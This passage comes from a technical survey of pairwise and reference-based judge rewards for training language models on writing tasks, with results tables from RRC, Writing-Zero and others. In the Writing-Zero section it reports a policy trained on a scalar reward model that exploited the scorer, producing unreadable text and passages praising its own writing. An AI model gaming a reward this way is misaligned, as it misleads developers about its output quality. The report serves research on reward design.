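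Gradually replacing the references raised the average score on three writing benchmarks to 84.49, from 82.17 without reinforcement learning. The average was 83.41 with references of mixed strength in no particular order and 83.83 with a fixed schedule from easy to hard. The trained policies' averages had standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.5, so the advantage of gradual replacement over the fixed schedule is uncertain.

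The replacement rule replaces a reference after a single win. A policy that beats a reference only 20% of the time still moves on to a harder one after five attempts on average, and it never moves back. A judge's mistake can therefore move a prompt to a harder reference too early. The average reward also no longer measures progress, because it can fall when the policy starts to face harder references.

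Lei and colleagues always showed the judge the policy's response second, because they expected it to favor whichever text came first. This takes half as many calls as judging each pair in both orders, and in effect makes the reference stronger. If the bias is the same for all of the policy's responses to a prompt, it makes losses more common without favoring any of those responses over the others.

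A separate test compared this reward with absolute scores from a judge that saw no reference. The policy scored 86.98 on WritingBench with the reference and 84.50 without it. The comparison may have helped the judge distinguish between responses, but the reference also gave it an example of good writing that the absolute judge lacked.

### Wins over several fixed references

Wang and colleagues developed RRC after finding that a judge's skill at ranking responses did not carry over to scoring them. They trained a scalar reward model and a judge that reasoned in text before choosing between two responses, both from the same small model and the same human preferences. The reasoning judge ranked pairs much more accurately. They then trained a policy using the reasoning judge's probability of preferring a response to the policy's most likely answer as the reward. This policy won 31.4% of comparisons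 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2, barely more than the 30.5% with the scalar model.

One reason may be that a judge's reasoning usually ends in a firm verdict, so the judge's probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues found that 88% of the probabilities from a related judge, which rated single responses, were below 0.1 or above 0.9. With only one reference, a reward based on such probabilities distinguishes little more than wins from losses, and a response that barely beats the reference gets almost the same reward as one that is far better.

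RRC instead counts wins over several opponents, which are either the other responses in the group or references that a fixed model wrote before training. With eight references, a response can have zero to eight wins, so the reward has nine possible values even if every verdict is certain. The table shows results for larger judges, with 8 billion parameters, and a policy that reasons before it answers. In the rows with voting, the judge repeated each comparison eight times and the majority decided.

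| Reward | AlpacaEval2 (%) | WildBench | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.4 | 46.6 | – |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 8.2 |
| Probability of beating the most likely answer | 35.8 | 48.3 | 10.5 |
| Wins over the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 13.2 |
| Wins over the group, with voting | 40.0 | 57.8 | 15.2 |
| Wins over fixed references | 39.4 | 58.1 | 10.6 |
| Wins over fixed references, with voting | 41.3 | 59.8 | 11.8 |

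WildBench scores each response individually, so the improvement there shows that the benefit was not limited to tests that compare responses in pairs.

Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. In a test with the smaller judges, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge calls as RRC. The probability method reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% for wins over the group and 35.8% for wins over fixed references. Repeating a comparison makes the verdict on one opponent more reliable, while adding an opponent compares the response with another level of quality. The greater variety of opponents could therefore explain much of the improvement, whether the reward uses wins or probabilities.

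The results do not show that fixed references are better than the group's own responses. AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the two methods. With the smaller judges, scoring responses by their wins over the group did slightly better.

Fixed references save comparisons only if there are few of them. For a group of eight responses, comparing all pairs takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each response with eight references takes 64. Training with the references was still faster in these runs, so the number of comparisons cannot explain the speedup.

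More references improved the policy, but eight or 16 gave much of the benefit, and with 256 the results leveled off or fell slightly. Sampling error explains part of this pattern. If a response beats half of all possible references, its measured win rate has a standard error of 18 percentage points with eight references, 12.5 with 16 and 3 with 256. Wang and colleagues suggest that a very large set also contains many similar references, which add little information.

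One argument for fixed references is that they make training more stable because the standard doesn't move with the policy. This advantage is limited if a single scale of strength explains the judge's verdicts, because a stronger response then has a higher win rate against both fixed and changing opponents. Fixed references matter more when preferences are cyclic. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If every reference is A, the win rates are 50% for A, 30% for B and 70% for C, whatever the policy currently writes. Training can then settle on C instead of cycling, but only because the developer chose A as the reference. B would still beat the final policy 70% of the time.

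### Absolute, single-reference and all-pairs rewards compared

Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta compared absolute, reference-based and all-pairs rewards from the same judge. The policy and the judge were separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B. Training used 1,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses to each.

For the absolute reward, the judge scored each response alone. For the single-reference reward, it compared a randomly chosen response, which the paper calls the pivot, with each of the others in both orders. For the all-pairs reward, it compared every pair in both orders. The judge scored each response in a pair from 0 to 10, and a response's reward was its average score over its comparisons. In a fourth version, the judge scored three responses at a time.

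The table shows the number of judge calls per group and the resulting win rates. The AlpacaEval figures are for version 2.0, with and without a correction for length. The last two columns are from ArenaHard 2.0.

| Reward | Judge calls | AlpacaEval, corrected (%) | AlpacaEval, uncorrected (%) | Hard prompts (%) | Creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
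| Absolute | 8 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Single reference | 14 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All sets of three | At least 56 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs beat using a single reference in every column, but required four times as many calls. Using a single reference was only slightly better than absolute scoring on three measures and worse on the fourth, the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate. Correcting for length changed the result least for the policy trained with a single reference, which suggests this policy gained less from writing longer answers.

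On hard prompts, the 95% intervals are about ±0.8 points, so the advantage of comparing all pairs over comparing with a single reference is fairly clear. On creative writing, the intervals of all four trained policies overlap. The experiment used a very small judge, and a stronger one might benefit less from repeated comparisons.

In this experiment, the reward is the score a response receives when judged alongside the pivot. Two responses that both beat the pivot can therefore earn different rewards, such as 7 and 9, whereas a reward based only on wins would treat them as equal.

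### Keeping the level that a reference supplies

A developer can use a fixed reference to measure how good a group of responses is, but within-group normalization removes this information from the update. If all eight responses in a group beat the reference, or all eight lose to it, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change.

The policy can still learn to beat the reference, because subtracting the group mean does not change the average direction of the update. But it learns this only from mixed groups, which may be rare.

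One way to use the uniform groups is to subtract a fixed baseline of one half instead of the group mean. Each win then has an advantage of +0.5 and each loss −0.5. A group of eight wins makes all eight responses more likely, and a group of eight losses makes them all less likely. The average update still points toward a higher win rate.

A baseline of one half makes the update noisier. The average squared advantage is always 0.25, whereas with the true win rate, p, as the baseline it would be p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at a win rate of 95%. Groups whose responses all win or all lose then contribute to the update, but they push the policy hard towards or away from whatever responses it sampled. When a whole group loses, the update also shifts probability from those responses to others that the judge has not seen, which may be no better.

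*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used such a baseline, with a random response from the group as the reference. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise, without further normalization. This is the same as a baseline of one half, apart from the scale. That baseline suits a reference drawn from the group because the policy wins about half its comparisons with its own samples at every stage of training. Jia and colleagues considered using good responses from earlier groups as references, but rejected the idea because those responses became outdated as the policy improved.

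A random reference may be very good or very bad, which would give almost every response in the group the same advantage. The algorithm therefore discards a group if the absolute value of the sum of its advantages exceeds 60% of the group size. In a group of 16, this keeps only groups with 4 to 12 wins. If the judge ranks the responses strictly and the reference counts as losing to itself, every number of wins from 0 to 15 is equally likely, so the filter discards 7 in 16 groups on average. With a noisier judge, it would discard fewer.

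Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base on Chinese writing tasks. Their policy improved from 1.23 to 3.84 on their own test, which a separate reward model scored. A second policy, trained by GRPO on a scalar reward model's scores, reached 2.83. The second policy produced largely unreadable text early in training, but it scored higher on WritingBench than the first (8.87 vs. 8.29). Its responses also contained much longer passages that explained or praised the quality of the writing.

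The pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar model on both of the paper's writing tests (57.5% vs. 64.7% on one and 54.8% vs. 62.8% on the other), but it was harder to exploit. The experiment does not show how much the random reference contributed, because the judge, its training data and the algorithm all differed. For policies that started from a fine-tuned model, human evaluators preferred the pairwise version on 28 prompts and the scalar version on 18, and saw no difference on 120, a result that could easily be due to chance.

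A learned baseline can also keep the level in a single update. Lei and colleagues mainly used Proximal Policy Optimization, which estimates the expected reward with a second network. If that network predicts a loss, a win produces a positive advantage even when every other response to the prompt wins too. Over time, however, the network learns to predict wins, so this advantage shrinks. When Lei and colleagues used GRPO instead, the average over the three writing benchmarks was almost the same, 84.51 compared with 84.49, so losing the level within groups did not visibly hurt performance.

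With numerical scores, the reference's own score can serve as the baseline. Suppose four letters score 6, 7, 7 and 8. If the reference scores 9, their advantages are −3, −2, −2 and −1, and if it scores 5, they are +1, +2, +2 and +3. Subtracting the group mean from these values gives −1, 0, 0 and +1 in both cases. The reference's score disappears, because

(S_i − S_ref) − (S̄ − S_ref) = S_i − S̄

where S_i is the score of letter i, S_ref is the reference's score and S̄ is the mean score of the group.

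The reference still helps after normalization if the judge scores it again beside each response. Suppose the judge is one point stricter in one call and gives the response 6 instead of 7 and the reference 7 instead of 8. The difference is −1 either way, so the error doesn't affect the response's advantage. QUEST's ratio cancels an error that multiplies both totals by the same factor, but only partly cancels one that subtracts the same amount from both.

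*QUEST* also uses GRPO, so a group of reports that all earn the same reward produces no update. Its reward bands still make the update depend partly on how high the scores are, because they determine which score differences change the reward. Scores of 0.43, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.51 earn four different rewards, while scores of 0.51, 0.53, 0.55 and 0.60 all earn a reward of 1.

The full reward also depends on citations:

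R = 0.75 · s + 0.25 · f · s

where s is the reward from the bands and f is the share of checked citations that support the report's claims. Once every report in a group matches the reference, only f can differ, so the update from that group depends on citations alone.
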